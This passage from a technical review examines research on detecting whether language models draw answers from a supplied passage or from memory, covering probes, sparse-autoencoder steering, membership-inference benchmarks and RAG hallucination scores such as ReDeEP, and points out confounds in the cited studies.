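The conflict probes may also detect edited text. NQSwap comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the answer throughout a passage with another name from the dataset. In one altered passage about the First World War, the United States declares war on Taiwan. Longpre and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged that the new name fit grammatically in 84 per cent of altered passages, compared with 98 per cent for the originals. In the probing experiment, every contradictory passage was altered and every supporting one was not, so a probe could score well by recognising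 passages that read strangely. A useful control would swap names in passages about facts that the model doesn't know. If the probe still detected a conflict, it would be responding to the edit instead of a disagreement with memory.

Zhao and colleagues also found that Llama-3-8B's residual-stream vectors were more skewed between layers 20 and 30 when the model used the passage than when it answered from memory, meaning that fewer coordinates held most of their size. The vectors $(4,0,0,0)$ and $(2,2,2,2)$ have the same length, but the first is more skewed. The overall size of the vectors did not differ much between the two sources. The pattern appeared in both models and on all three datasets, but the paper doesn't explain it.

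### Sparse-autoencoder features

In the follow-up study, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) looked for individual features associated with each source by passing the vector at the last token of the prompt through a sparse autoencoder. They used NQSwap and Macnoise, another set of questions with contradictory passages.

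They ranked the features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about an answer's source. Suppose half of the answers come from context, and a feature is active for 80 per cent of those answers and 20 per cent of the answers from memory. Its mutual information is about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1, and guessing the source from this feature alone would be right 80 per cent of the time.

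Zhao and colleagues used the top features to steer the model rather than to classify its answers. In ordinary steering of this kind, as *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes it, a single feature supplies the steering vector, which the experimenter scales to a chosen strength. Zhao and colleagues' method, SPARE, changes a set of features at once. To steer towards memory, it calculates

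$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, c_i), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(m_i - z_i,\, 0)$$

Here $z_i$ is a feature's current value. For features associated with context, $c_i$ is the average value when the model uses context, and for features associated with memory, $m_i$ is the average value when it uses memory. All other entries of $c$ and $m$ are zero. For example, SPARE removes 2 from a context feature with a value of 3 and an average of 2, and adds 1 to a memory feature with a value of 0.5 and an average of 1.5. It then converts both changes back into residual-stream vectors and scales them.

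The table gives the percentage of NQSwap questions on which the model produced the intended answer:

| Model | Layers edited | From memory, before and after steering | From context, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12–15 | 22.2 → 43.8 | 41.7 → 69.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13–16 | 26.6 → 47.5 | 42.7 → 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23–25, 29–31 | 26.3 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 73.8 |

These few features clearly affect which answer the model gives. In Gemma-2-9B, SPARE used less than 0.05 per cent of the features in the edited layers. Steering towards memory was again harder than steering towards context, and the steered models gave the remembered answer less than half the time. For Llama-3-8B, prompting with examples of the desired behaviour did almost as well as SPARE, succeeding 43.7 per cent of the time for memory and 73.4 per cent for context.

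None of these percentages measures detection. Zhao and colleagues select features that predict the source before the model answers, but they don't report how accurately those features would classify new answers. Features that steer a model well may still classify its answers poorly.

### Older conflict studies and their figures

The result of a conflict depends heavily on how researchers write it. Longpre and colleagues found that question-answering models often ignored altered passages. They fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage and measured the memorisation ratio

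$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substituted ones. If a model gives the original answer 20 per cent of the time, the substitute 50 per cent and something else 30 per cent, the ratio is about 0.29. T5 gave the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time when trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and up to 75 per cent when trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The ratio rose with model size, and was higher for questions from the training data.

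Jeripity Venkata cites Longpre and colleagues as finding that models kept to memory 47 per cent of the time, and contrasts this with Xie and colleagues, whose models followed fluent false passages 96 per cent of the time. The 47 per cent figure does not show the large difference between the two training sets. Jeripity Venkata attributes the contrast between the studies to coherence, because replacing one name leaves the rest of a passage consistent with the original answer. That is plausible, and Gemma-2B also gave the correct capital less often after a coherent paragraph than after one false sentence. But the two studies also used different models and training, and Jeripity Venkata did not test coherence directly.

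Two other parts of this comparison are less secure. Jeripity Venkata cites *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) as showing that memorisation is below 3.6 per cent when a model receives 50 to 100 passages, but the 2022 paper also reports that 2 to 15 per cent remains even when all the passages are altered. Jeripity Venkata also says that a paper by Xie and colleagues and one by Augenstein and colleagues contradict each other. The reference for the Augenstein paper has the same preprint number that Tighidet and colleagues give for Xie's, so both sides of the contradiction may come from one study.

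### Three regimes of conflict

Jeripity Venkata proposes that conflict studies cover three regimes, and that a different factor matters most in each. When the model simply receives one contradictory document, the document's quality matters most. When the model has already stated its own answer, how well it has learned the fact matters most. When the prompt specifies a source, the instruction matters most.

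Jeripity Venkata's own experiments are better evidence than the comparison of older studies, because they keep the questions and false sentences fixed. They used 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset that includes the popularity of each subject, and a subset of 100 for the instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence:

| Model | Sentence alone | Prompt says "You said…" | Model answered in an earlier turn | Told to use only the document | Told to use own knowledge |
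|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The instruction had the largest effect in every model except DeepSeek V3, where an earlier answer reduced reliance on the sentence more. However, 25.5 per cent of DeepSeek's answers in that condition matched neither source, so answers from memory don't account for all of the drop. For GPT-5.5, a reminder of its earlier answer made almost no difference, but placing that answer in a previous turn of the conversation lowered the rate by about 14 points.

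Models also stuck to well-known facts more often than to obscure ones. When GPT-5.5 had already given an answer, it followed the false sentence 94.6 per cent of the time for the least popular subjects and 71.0 per cent for the most popular. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6 per cent for well-known facts.) Some false answers were absurd, such as a sentence naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Llama 4 Maverick rejected some sentences of this kind, but that is weak evidence of how it would treat a plausible error.

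### Why this threatens transfer to natural text

The reliability of a detector's warnings depends on how often the model answers from memory. Suppose a probe labels 87 per cent of answers from each source correctly, and every GPT-5.5 answer that doesn't follow the false sentence counts as recall. When the context is the false sentence alone, about 16 in 1,000 answers come from memory. The probe finds 14 of them but mislabels 128 grounded answers as recall, so about one in ten of its warnings is right. When the model has already answered in an earlier turn, about 160 in 1,000 answers come from memory, and 56 per cent of the probe's warnings are right. This difference doesn't show up when the training and test sets contain equal numbers of answers from each source.

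The internal signal may also change, as it did for the two heads in Gemma-2B that reversed their effect after a coherent paragraph. A probe could rely on shortcuts that fail on other inputs. For example, it might detect the instruction if it was trained on prompts with different instructions, or implausibility if it was trained on implausible claims. Neither shortcut would help with a well-written document that contains a believable mistake.

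Tighidet and colleagues use held-out groups to test whether a probe works on new topics, but every prompt has the same two-sentence form. Zhao and colleagues report similar patterns on several datasets, but they don't report training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. There is reason to expect lower accuracy outside these conditions, since Hagström and colleagues, as cited by Jeripity Venkata, found that results from synthetic conflicts don't reliably carry over to real retrieval systems.

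A more convincing test would train a probe on single false sentences and apply it to coherent paragraphs and real retrieved documents, with equally familiar subjects in both classes. Even then, every label would come from a case where the passage contradicts the model's memory. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their probes leave out passages that agree with memory or are irrelevant to the question. When the passage and memory agree, the answer doesn't show which one the model used, so researchers need another way to establish the source before they can train or test a detector.

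## Detecting the source when memory and context do not disagree

Detectors trained on contradictions take their labels from the model's answer. When the passage and memory agree, both lead to the same answer, so the labels have to come from the design of the experiment. Boer and colleagues remove one source so that the model can only use the other. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) leave the passage in place and compare passages the model probably saw in training with passages it probably didn't.

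### Leaving the model only one source

Boer and colleagues call their dataset AttriWiki. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose up to three names from each passage. They then tested whether the model under study could produce each name without reading it. For the name "King Henry III", in a passage about the Battle of Evesham, there were three tests:

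1. A dialogue in which Alice can't remember who was king during the battle, and Bob is about to tell her.
2. A plain question asking who was king.
3. The passage itself, cut off just before the king's name first appears.

A name counted as "known" after a single success, which made it less likely that a name the model could recall would be labeled "unknown".

If the model could recall the name, GPT-4o-mini deleted every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini left the name in the passage and deleted a different one, so that both kinds of passage were edited similarly. GPT-4o-mini then added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named". This produced between 24,336 and 27,244 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

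In the recall examples, the model still uses the passage's description of the missing person or place to work out which name to recall. AttriWiki therefore labels the source of the name, not everything that influenced the answer.

### Probes over weighted layers

The main probe blends the vectors from all layers before it makes a prediction:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

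The weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and sum to 1, and the probe learns them together with $w$ and $b$. The result $p$ is the estimated probability that the model recalled the name. Suppose two layers have weights 0.8 and 0.2, their values of $w^\top h_\ell$ are 2 and −1, and $b$ is zero. The weighted sum is $1.6 - 0.2 = 1.4$, and $p$ is about 0.80.

Boer and colleagues read the vectors either at the first token the model generated or at the last token of the name. No Wikipedia article contributed examples to both training and test sets. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes:

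| Model | Last layer only, first token | Weighted layers, first token | Weighted layers, last token of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.841 | 0.918 | 0.947 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.935 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the weighted-layer scores by at most 0.014, to a maximum of 0.961. The linear probe relied mostly on the upper-middle layers. At the first token, its largest weights were at layer 16 of 32 in Llama, layer 19 of 32 in Mistral and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen.

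Words such as "countries" and "nationalities" were more common in the recall examples, while "born in" and "towns" were more common in the others. This vocabulary difference can't explain most of the probes' success, because the text-only classifiers reached at most 0.68. But those classifiers saw only the passages, so they couldn't check whether the model's answer appeared there. In AttriWiki, that check alone would label almost every example correctly, because the name is in the passage only when the intended source is context. The model's internal vectors may well indicate whether it is repeating a name from the prompt.

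### What the probe could be detecting instead

When the source is memory in AttriWiki, the model can always recall the name and the passage never contains it. Both conditions are reversed when the source is context. The probe could therefore learn to detect the source, whether the model can recall the name, or whether the passage contains it.

Boer and colleagues applied the trained probes to two other datasets without retraining. SQuAD contains questions about paragraphs that include the answer, and they kept only the questions that the model couldn't answer without the paragraph. WebQuestions contains factual questions with no passage. They also made three variants of SQuAD. The table gives the results for the linear probe at the first generated token:

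| Test | Does the model know the fact? | Is the answer in the passage? | Intended source | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | no | yes | context | context, 94.3–99.7% |
| WebQuestions | not checked | no passage | memory | memory, 96.7–99.9% |
| Irrelevant passage | yes | no | memory | memory, 92% |
| Decoy answer in an unrelated passage | presumably | yes | memory | memory, 72.4% |
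| Both sources available | yes | yes | none | context, 87.1% |

The probe detects more than whether the prompt contains a passage, since in the test with irrelevant passages it still labelled 92 per cent of answers as memory. The results on SQuAD and WebQuestions could not show this on their own. Each dataset has only one correct label, so a probe that detected only the presence of a passage would score 100 per cent on both.

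Boer and colleagues reasonably conclude that the probe does more than detect whether the model knows the fact. A probe that detected only stored knowledge would label answers as memory when both sources are available, but this one labelled 87.1 per cent of them as context.

It is harder to rule out that the probe checks whether the answer appears in the passage. A probe that did only this would pass every test except the decoy test, where it would always be wrong. The linear probe was right 72.4 per cent of the time on the decoy test in Llama-3.1-8B, the only model for which Boer and colleagues report it, so it doesn't rely on matching alone. But it was still wrong in more than a quarter of cases, and the small neural network was right in only 54.1 per cent. Some of these apparent errors may be correct classifications, because Boer and colleagues didn't verify that the decoy passages were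 irrelevant.

The probe might instead detect whether the passage supports the answer, even when the model did not use the passage. That would explain all five results. With both sources available, such a probe would output "context" even if the model had recalled every answer. Boer and colleagues take the 87.1 per cent as evidence that models default to the passage when either source would do. They may be right, but the figure comes from the probe's own classifications, which no independent labels confirm.

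Models made more errors when the probe indicated that they had used the wrong source, which gives the probe some outside support. The test paired known facts with irrelevant passages, where only memory could help, and unknown facts with relevant passages, where only the passage could help. The largest relative rise in the error rate was about 70 per cent, with irrelevant passages, which would take an error rate of 20 per cent to 34 per cent. We would expect such a rise if the model had drawn on an irrelevant passage, but hard questions could also both raise the error rate and make the probe less accurate.

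### Comparing runs with and without the passage

Yu and colleagues study the case where memory and context agree. A model that has memorised a document can write text that matches it whether or not it uses the copy in the prompt, so the match does not show which source it used. They call this problem the attribution blind spot. Their method, computational reality monitoring, takes its name from psychology, where reality monitoring is how people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they imagined.

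The method runs the model once with the passage and once without it, and compares the vectors at the last token. For each chosen layer it computes

$$s_\ell = (h_\ell^c - h_\ell^0) \cdot v_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell^c$ is the vector with the passage, $h_\ell^0$ is the vector without it, and $v_\ell$ is the direction along which the difference $h_\ell^c - h_\ell^0$ varies most across 100 calibration passages. For example, if $h^0 = (1,2)$, $h^c = (4,3)$ and $v = (1,0)$, the reading is 3. A logistic regression combines the readings from 10 to 23 layers.

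The regression predicts whether a passage was in the model's training data (a member) or not (a non-member). Yu and colleagues used 250 passages of 128 tokens from WikiMIA, a benchmark built from Wikipedia pages, with equal numbers of members and non-members. They tested nine versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5. The AUC ranged from 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the passage scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

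The regression also used features of the model's outputs, such as how much the generated text changed when the passage was added. Removing these features changed the AUC by at most 0.023, so nearly all of the signal comes from the internal vectors.

Yu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.778 for Llama-3.1-8B in their main results but 0.957 in several later comparisons. Using more layers doesn't seem to explain the difference, because one of the later tables gives 0.957 with only 11 layers, fewer than in the main results. They also used the membership labels to choose $v_\ell$, which raised the AUC to between 0.969 and 0.981 in three models. By their description, the 250 passages used to evaluate this direction included the 100 labelled passages used to choose it. This overlap probably inflates the score, because a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions can easily fit 100 examples.

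### What the noise tests measure

To find out which layers matter, Yu and colleagues added random noise to blocks of layers in both runs and measured how far the AUC fell. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, noise in layers 4 to 8 lowered the AUC by about 0.4, while noise in layers 19 to 23 lowered it by 0.03 to 0.05. In Mistral-7B, noise in the middle layers lowered the AUC by up to 0.045, and in Llama-3.1-8B, noise in the late layers lowered it by up to 0.021.

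Yu and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that the selected layers help carry information about membership. But noise in roughly the first eight layers lowered the AUC by 0.26 to 0.41 in all three models, presumably because it corrupts all later computation. Layers 4 to 8 of the Qwen model are mostly among these early layers, so the large drop there isn't specific to the layers the method selected. In a separate test, replacing the last token's vector at a chosen layer with the corresponding vector from the run without the passage changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

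These experiments also measure only how well the detector works, not whether the model's answer changes, so they can't show that any of these layers perform recall.

### Training exposure is not the source of an answer

At best, the method of Yu and colleagues detects whether passages from the training data tend to affect the model differently from new ones. They state that it doesn't identify the source of any individual answer. A model can use a passage from the prompt even if the same passage was in its training data.

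Yu and colleagues call membership a necessary but not sufficient condition for source attribution. Even "necessary" seems too strong. An article about the Eiffel Tower written after a model's training would be a non-member, but the model could still recall from other texts that the tower is in Paris. They acknowledge elsewhere that a new passage can trigger recall if it resembles the training data. Such resemblance is common. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that, on average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles from the Pile's test set also appeared somewhere in its training set.

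Yu and colleagues also built a prototype that monitors requests as they arrive. It flags passages with unusual readings instead of applying the trained regression. In a test with 100 requests, half of them with member passages, it flagged 12. Even if all 12 were members, it missed 76 per cent of the members. The reported speed is also doubtful. They give an average of 238 milliseconds for a model with 14 billion parameters on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, but at two bytes per parameter the weights alone would need about 28 gigabytes.

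### Does the date of the passage explain the signal?

Members and non-members in WikiMIA differ in age as well as in training exposure. Shi, Ajith and colleagues built the benchmark in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), using 394 Wikipedia event pages written before 2017 (members) and 394 pages about events after 1 January 2023 (non-members). Yu and colleagues date the members to before March 2017 and the non-members to after February 2018, but they say they used the splits supplied with the dataset, so the original dates presumably apply.

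The age difference is often obvious from the text. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) lists non-members about the 95th Academy Awards "on March 12, 2023" and the 2023 Tokyo Marathon. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how far such clues go without using a language model at all. They counted how many members each method found while wrongly labelling 5 per cent of non-members as members:

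| Method | Uses a language model? | Members found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best published attack | yes | 43.2 |
| Latest date in the text is before 2023 | no | 52.3 |
| Classifier based on which words appear | no | 94.7 |

The word-based classifier's result implies an AUC of at least $0.95 \times 0.947$, or about 0.90. Yu and colleagues exceeded 0.90 on only two of their nine models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different numbers and lengths of passages, but it means wording alone could account for a signal as strong as theirs.

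Subtracting the run without the passage doesn't solve this problem, because the difference between the two runs contains everything the passage added, including its date and vocabulary.

Yu and colleagues checked whether the signal came from the passages' topics by matching each member with the most similar non-member. The AUC changed by no more than 0.06 in three models. However, passages matched by topic can still differ in date. If the 2015 Academy Awards were paired with the 2023 ceremony, the year would still reveal which was the member. Yu and colleagues also shuffled the labels at random, which brought the AUC down to about 0.5. This shows that the classifier wasn't simply fitting noise, but shuffling would also bring the AUC down to about 0.5 for a classifier that relied on dates.

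The membership labels are doubtful for these models. Shi and colleagues designed the benchmark for models trained before the 2023 events, but Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024 and may well have trained on Wikipedia pages from 2023. Other researchers have accounted for this. *MIA-Tuner* (2024) calls the benchmark "somewhat outdated" for newer models and moves the cut-off for non-members to March 2024. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses older models, including Pythia and Llama 2, whose training dates fit the original split. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also uses older models for this reason.

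If both groups of passages were in a model's training data, a detector that separates them well must rely on some other difference, perhaps their date or how often each page appeared in the data, since older pages have had more time to be copied across the web. The weak results from the probability-based methods fit this explanation. Shi and colleagues' method had an average AUC of 0.72 on older models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 on newer ones. Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak memorisation of individual tokens in modern models, which is also possible.

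Results from a second benchmark, BookMIA, have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues chose non-member books that were first published in 2023, although Yu and colleagues describe the non-members as books left out of Books3, a collection used for training. Yu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97 on BookMIA when the model continues a snippet. Das and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.914 on the same benchmark using only the words in the snippets, and 0.803 when no author appeared in both the training and test sets.

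A placebo test could show whether the detector responds to a text's date rather than to the text's presence in the training data. Pythia's training data, the Pile, was assembled in 2020, so it contains no Wikipedia pages from 2021 or 2023. Researchers could train the detector to tell pages from those two years apart. If it does so about as well as it separates members from non-members of the training data, its signal is probably not evidence of training exposure.

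### Two accounts of MIMIR

Yu and colleagues also tested the detector with three models on MIMIR, another membership benchmark, where it performed at chance, with an AUC between 0.485 and 0.552. They argue that the method needs members and non-members from similar sources, whereas MIMIR's members are documents from the Pile and its non-members are Wikipedia and patent documents, so membership is confounded with the origin of the text.

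Duan and colleagues, who created MIMIR, describe it differently. For each kind of text, they took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. Both groups in the Wikipedia part, which Yu and colleagues used, are therefore Wikipedia articles from the same collection. An appendix to *The Attribution Blind Spot* gives the same description, which contradicts the explanation elsewhere in the paper. That explanation also doesn't fit the result, because a difference in origin should make the two groups easier to separate.

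The simplest reading is that the signal disappears when members and non-members have the same distribution of dates and wording. Duan and colleagues found much the same when they tested five existing detection methods on the Pythia models. No method had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code, and the best result on Wikipedia was 0.579. They attribute the better results on WikiMIA to the difference in dates between its members and non-members.

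But the MIMIR result isn't a fair test of the new method either. The Pile's split shows which articles a model saw in training only if the model was trained on the Pile, as Pythia was. Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 were trained on other data, and training sets often include Wikipedia, so these models may have seen the articles from both halves. In that case, any method would perform at chance. Running the detector on Pythia with the same articles would give a clearer answer, because the labels would be correct and the two groups of articles would be similar.

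### How to label the source when both agree

Yu and colleagues say that closing the gap requires examples in which the experimenter has forced the model to use one source. AttriWiki provides such examples, but only where the other source is missing. To cover cases where the sources agree, researchers could invent facts, then teach a random half of them to one copy of a model and the other half to a second copy. Random assignment would prevent a fact's date or wording from revealing whether a model had learned it, which is why Das and colleagues recommend random splits for membership tests.

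Both copies would answer every question twice, once with a passage that states the fact and once with a similar passage that doesn't:

| | Passage states the answer | Passage doesn't state the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model has learned the fact | both sources available | memory |
| Model hasn't learned the fact | context | neither source |

AttriWiki contains only the two cases labelled "memory" and "context". The design here would pair every prompt with both a model that has learned the fact and one that hasn't, so a classifier that saw only the text couldn't tell the two pairings apart.

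Answers to which both memory and context contribute still need a label. Researchers could weaken each source in turn and measure how much the logit of the answer falls. Checking only whether the answer changes would miss these contributions. In the earlier example, where memory adds 6 to the logit for Paris and the passage adds 7, the model answers Paris with either source alone. But the logit falls from 13 to 6 without the passage and to 7 without the memory, so both sources contributed about equally and "mixed" would be a more accurate label than "memory" or "context".

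The method of removal also matters, because a passage can suppress recall. Suppose the passage contributes 7 to the answer's logit but reduces memory's contribution from 6 to 2, for a total of 9. If researchers delete the passage, memory's contribution returns to 6 and the logit falls by only 3. They could instead block the final position's attention to the answer in the passage, which leaves the passage's other effects in place. If the model copies the answer through that route, the logit falls by the full 7. The second copy of the model, which has read the same passage but never learned the fact, would have a logit of 7. That is a fall of only 2, so this answer came mostly from context.

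Researchers could then train a detector on some of these labelled answers and test whether it predicts the source of the others. In every case, the model knows the fact and the passage states it, so neither property would help the detector tell the sources apart. Researchers could vary how often the model sees each fact in training, to get some answers that come mostly from memory and others that come mostly from context. The detector would then have to predict the source better than a rule that uses only those counts. Otherwise, it might only be measuring how familiar the fact is to the model.

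Facts taught in this way may not behave like those a model learns during its original training. Das and colleagues point to the DataComp-LM models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on random samples of a much larger pool of text. With these models, researchers could run a test on natural text with reliable labels for whether each document was in the training data. But a fact in an excluded document may also appear in many included ones, so researchers would still have to test whether the model knows each fact.

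## Scores from attention and feed-forward layers on retrieval-based answers

In most research on RAG answers, the labels come from people who compare each answer with the retrieved documents and mark any part that the documents contradict or don't support. These researchers call such a part a hallucination, even when it is true. Several groups have tried to predict these labels by measuring how much a model draws on the documents and how much on its memory. Their detectors work on ordinary answers, including those where the documents and the model's memory agree. But the labels only record whether the documents support an answer, so they can't confirm whether the model took it from the documents or from memory.

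### Unsupported, false and recalled

The most widely used dataset is *RAGTruth* (2024), which contains nearly 18,000 answers that models wrote without being told to make mistakes. The answers come from six models, which *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) lists as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The tasks are answering questions, summarising news and turning structured data into text. Annotators marked individual words. *CORTEX* (2026) calls it the only known public RAG benchmark with human annotations detailed enough to test a detector token by token.

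Each mark records whether the text conflicts with the documents or adds baseless information, and whether the case is evident or subtle. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any marked text. By that rule, 4.4 per cent of GPT-4's answers to the dataset's questions are hallucinated, compared with 51.2 per cent of Llama-2-7B's.

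As *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) points out, most benchmarks for RAG answers, including RAGTruth, test whether the documents support a claim rather than whether it is true. Whether the model recalled the claim is a third property, and it doesn't follow from the other two:

| What the model does | Supported? | True? | Recalled? |
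|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls Paris when the passage also says Paris | yes | yes | yes |
| Copies Rome from a false passage | yes | no | no |
| Adds from memory that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower | no | yes | yes |
| Miscalculates a percentage from figures in the passage | no | no | no |

A perfect detector of unsupported text would flag the last two answers and pass the first two. If it were used to detect recall, it would misclassify the first and last answers.

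### The two scores in ReDeEP

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, compute one score from attention heads and another from feed-forward layers. The external context score measures how closely each token of the answer resembles the part of the documents that a head attends to. For answer token $n$ and head $h$ in layer $l$, they take the 10 per cent of document tokens with the most attention and call this set $I$. They average the final-layer vectors of these tokens and compare the average with the answer token's own final-layer vector, $x_n^L$:

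$$E_n^{l,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n^L}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x_n^L\rVert}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^L$$

This is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the attended tokens have vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, their average is $(0.8,0.4)$. An answer token with vector $(1,0)$ then scores 0.89, and one with vector $(0,1)$ scores 0.45.

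A high score doesn't show that the head supplied the answer. If the model recalls Paris while a head attends to "Paris" in the passage, the two vectors may be as similar as if the head had copied the word.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before the layer ($x_n^{\text{mid},l}$) and just after it ($x_n^l$), which gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

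$$P_n^l = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\text{mid},l})\,\Vert\,q(x_n^l)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\Vert\,r) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i r_i \ln\frac{r_i}{m_i}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+r)$$

Suppose the passage says Rome, and a layer changes the probabilities of Rome and Paris from $(0.8, 0.2)$ to $(0.3, 0.7)$. The average $m$ is $(0.55, 0.45)$. The two sums are about 0.138 and 0.127, so the divergence is about 0.13 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This change looks like recall overriding the passage, but the reverse change, from $(0.3, 0.7)$ to $(0.8, 0.2)$, has the same score even though it strengthens the passage's answer. The score therefore measures how much the layer changed the prediction, not whether it added a remembered fact.

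The score can also miss recall when the passage and memory agree. Suppose a layer adds 6 points to the logit of Paris. If Paris and Rome start with equal logits, the probability of Paris rises from 50 to 99.8 per cent and the divergence is 0.21 nats. If attention has already copied Paris from the passage and raised its logit 7 points above Rome's, Paris starts at 99.9 per cent and can hardly rise further, so the same contribution from memory produces a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. A passage may also suppress recall, but the score would fall in this example even if recall were unchanged.

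### Combining the scores

ReDeEP subtracts the context scores of selected heads from the parametric scores of selected layers, then averages over the answer's tokens:

$$H(\mathbf r) = \frac{1}{|\mathbf r|}\sum_{t \in \mathbf r}\Big(\sum_{l \in F}\alpha P_t^l - \sum_{(l,h) \in A}\beta E_t^{l,h}\Big)$$

Here $F$ is the set of selected feed-forward layers and $A$ is the set of selected attention heads. A high combined score suggests a hallucination. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, raising the parametric total by 0.3 has the same effect as lowering the context total by 0.5, so the combined score can't distinguish extra recall from failure to use the passage.

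Sun and colleagues call this a regression, but in their experiments they set $\alpha$ to 1 and tuned $\beta$ and the numbers of heads and layers for each model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth, the best token-level setting used 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers. They call the selected layers "Knowledge FFNs", a name that means little when it covers nearly every feed-forward layer.

The formula above is the token version. A faster chunk version splits the documents and the answer into short passages. For each answer chunk, it uses the attention from a given head in the generator only to select the document chunk that receives the most attention. A separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors, then measures the similarity between the two chunks. The parametric scores are averaged over the tokens in each answer chunk, then over chunks.

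### What Sun and colleagues found in Llama-2

Sun and colleagues compared truthful and hallucinated answers in RAGTruth's training set, using Llama-2-7B-chat. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average context scores for truthful answers. The heads' results are not independent, because every head's score for a token uses the same final-layer vector of that token. Annotators also mark text as hallucinated when it departs from the documents, so we would expect this text to resemble the documents less, whatever the heads were doing.

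Each head also has a copying score, estimated from its weights alone, which reflects how strongly the head raises the logits of the words it attends to. Across heads, this score had a correlation of 0.41 with the gap in context scores between truthful and hallucinated answers, and 0.46 with how well each head's context score predicted truthful answers. Copying behaviour therefore explains only about a fifth of the variation between heads on either measure.

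In 77.5 per cent of the hallucination cases that Sun and colleagues examined, GPT-4o judged that attention had reached the right part of the documents. They infer that the model usually finds the information but loses it before writing the answer. A detector that checked only where the model attends would miss many of these failures.

In the later layers, parametric scores were higher for hallucinated answers. To test whether the components affect the answer, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with noise and, separately, multiplied the outputs of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes made truthful answers less likely than the same changes to nearby components did. This is evidence that the components affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the feed-forward layers add remembered facts. Multiplying their outputs by ten may also disrupt the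 network in ways that never happen normally.

Another of their comparisons casts some doubt on the idea that the score measures recall. They compared hallucinated answers with truthful answers that the model could also give without the documents. The truthful answers had lower parametric scores, although the model could most easily have used memory for them. The passage may have suppressed recall, or the model may not have needed it. The model may also have recalled the answer without raising the score, as in the example where both sources favour Paris.

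### More feed-forward activity in correct citations

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern for citations. They had Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B write long reports from up to 15 documents, and labelled each citation by whether the cited document supports the claim. They measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, rather than using the logit lens, which they consider unreliable. At the citation number, these vectors were longer for correct citations.

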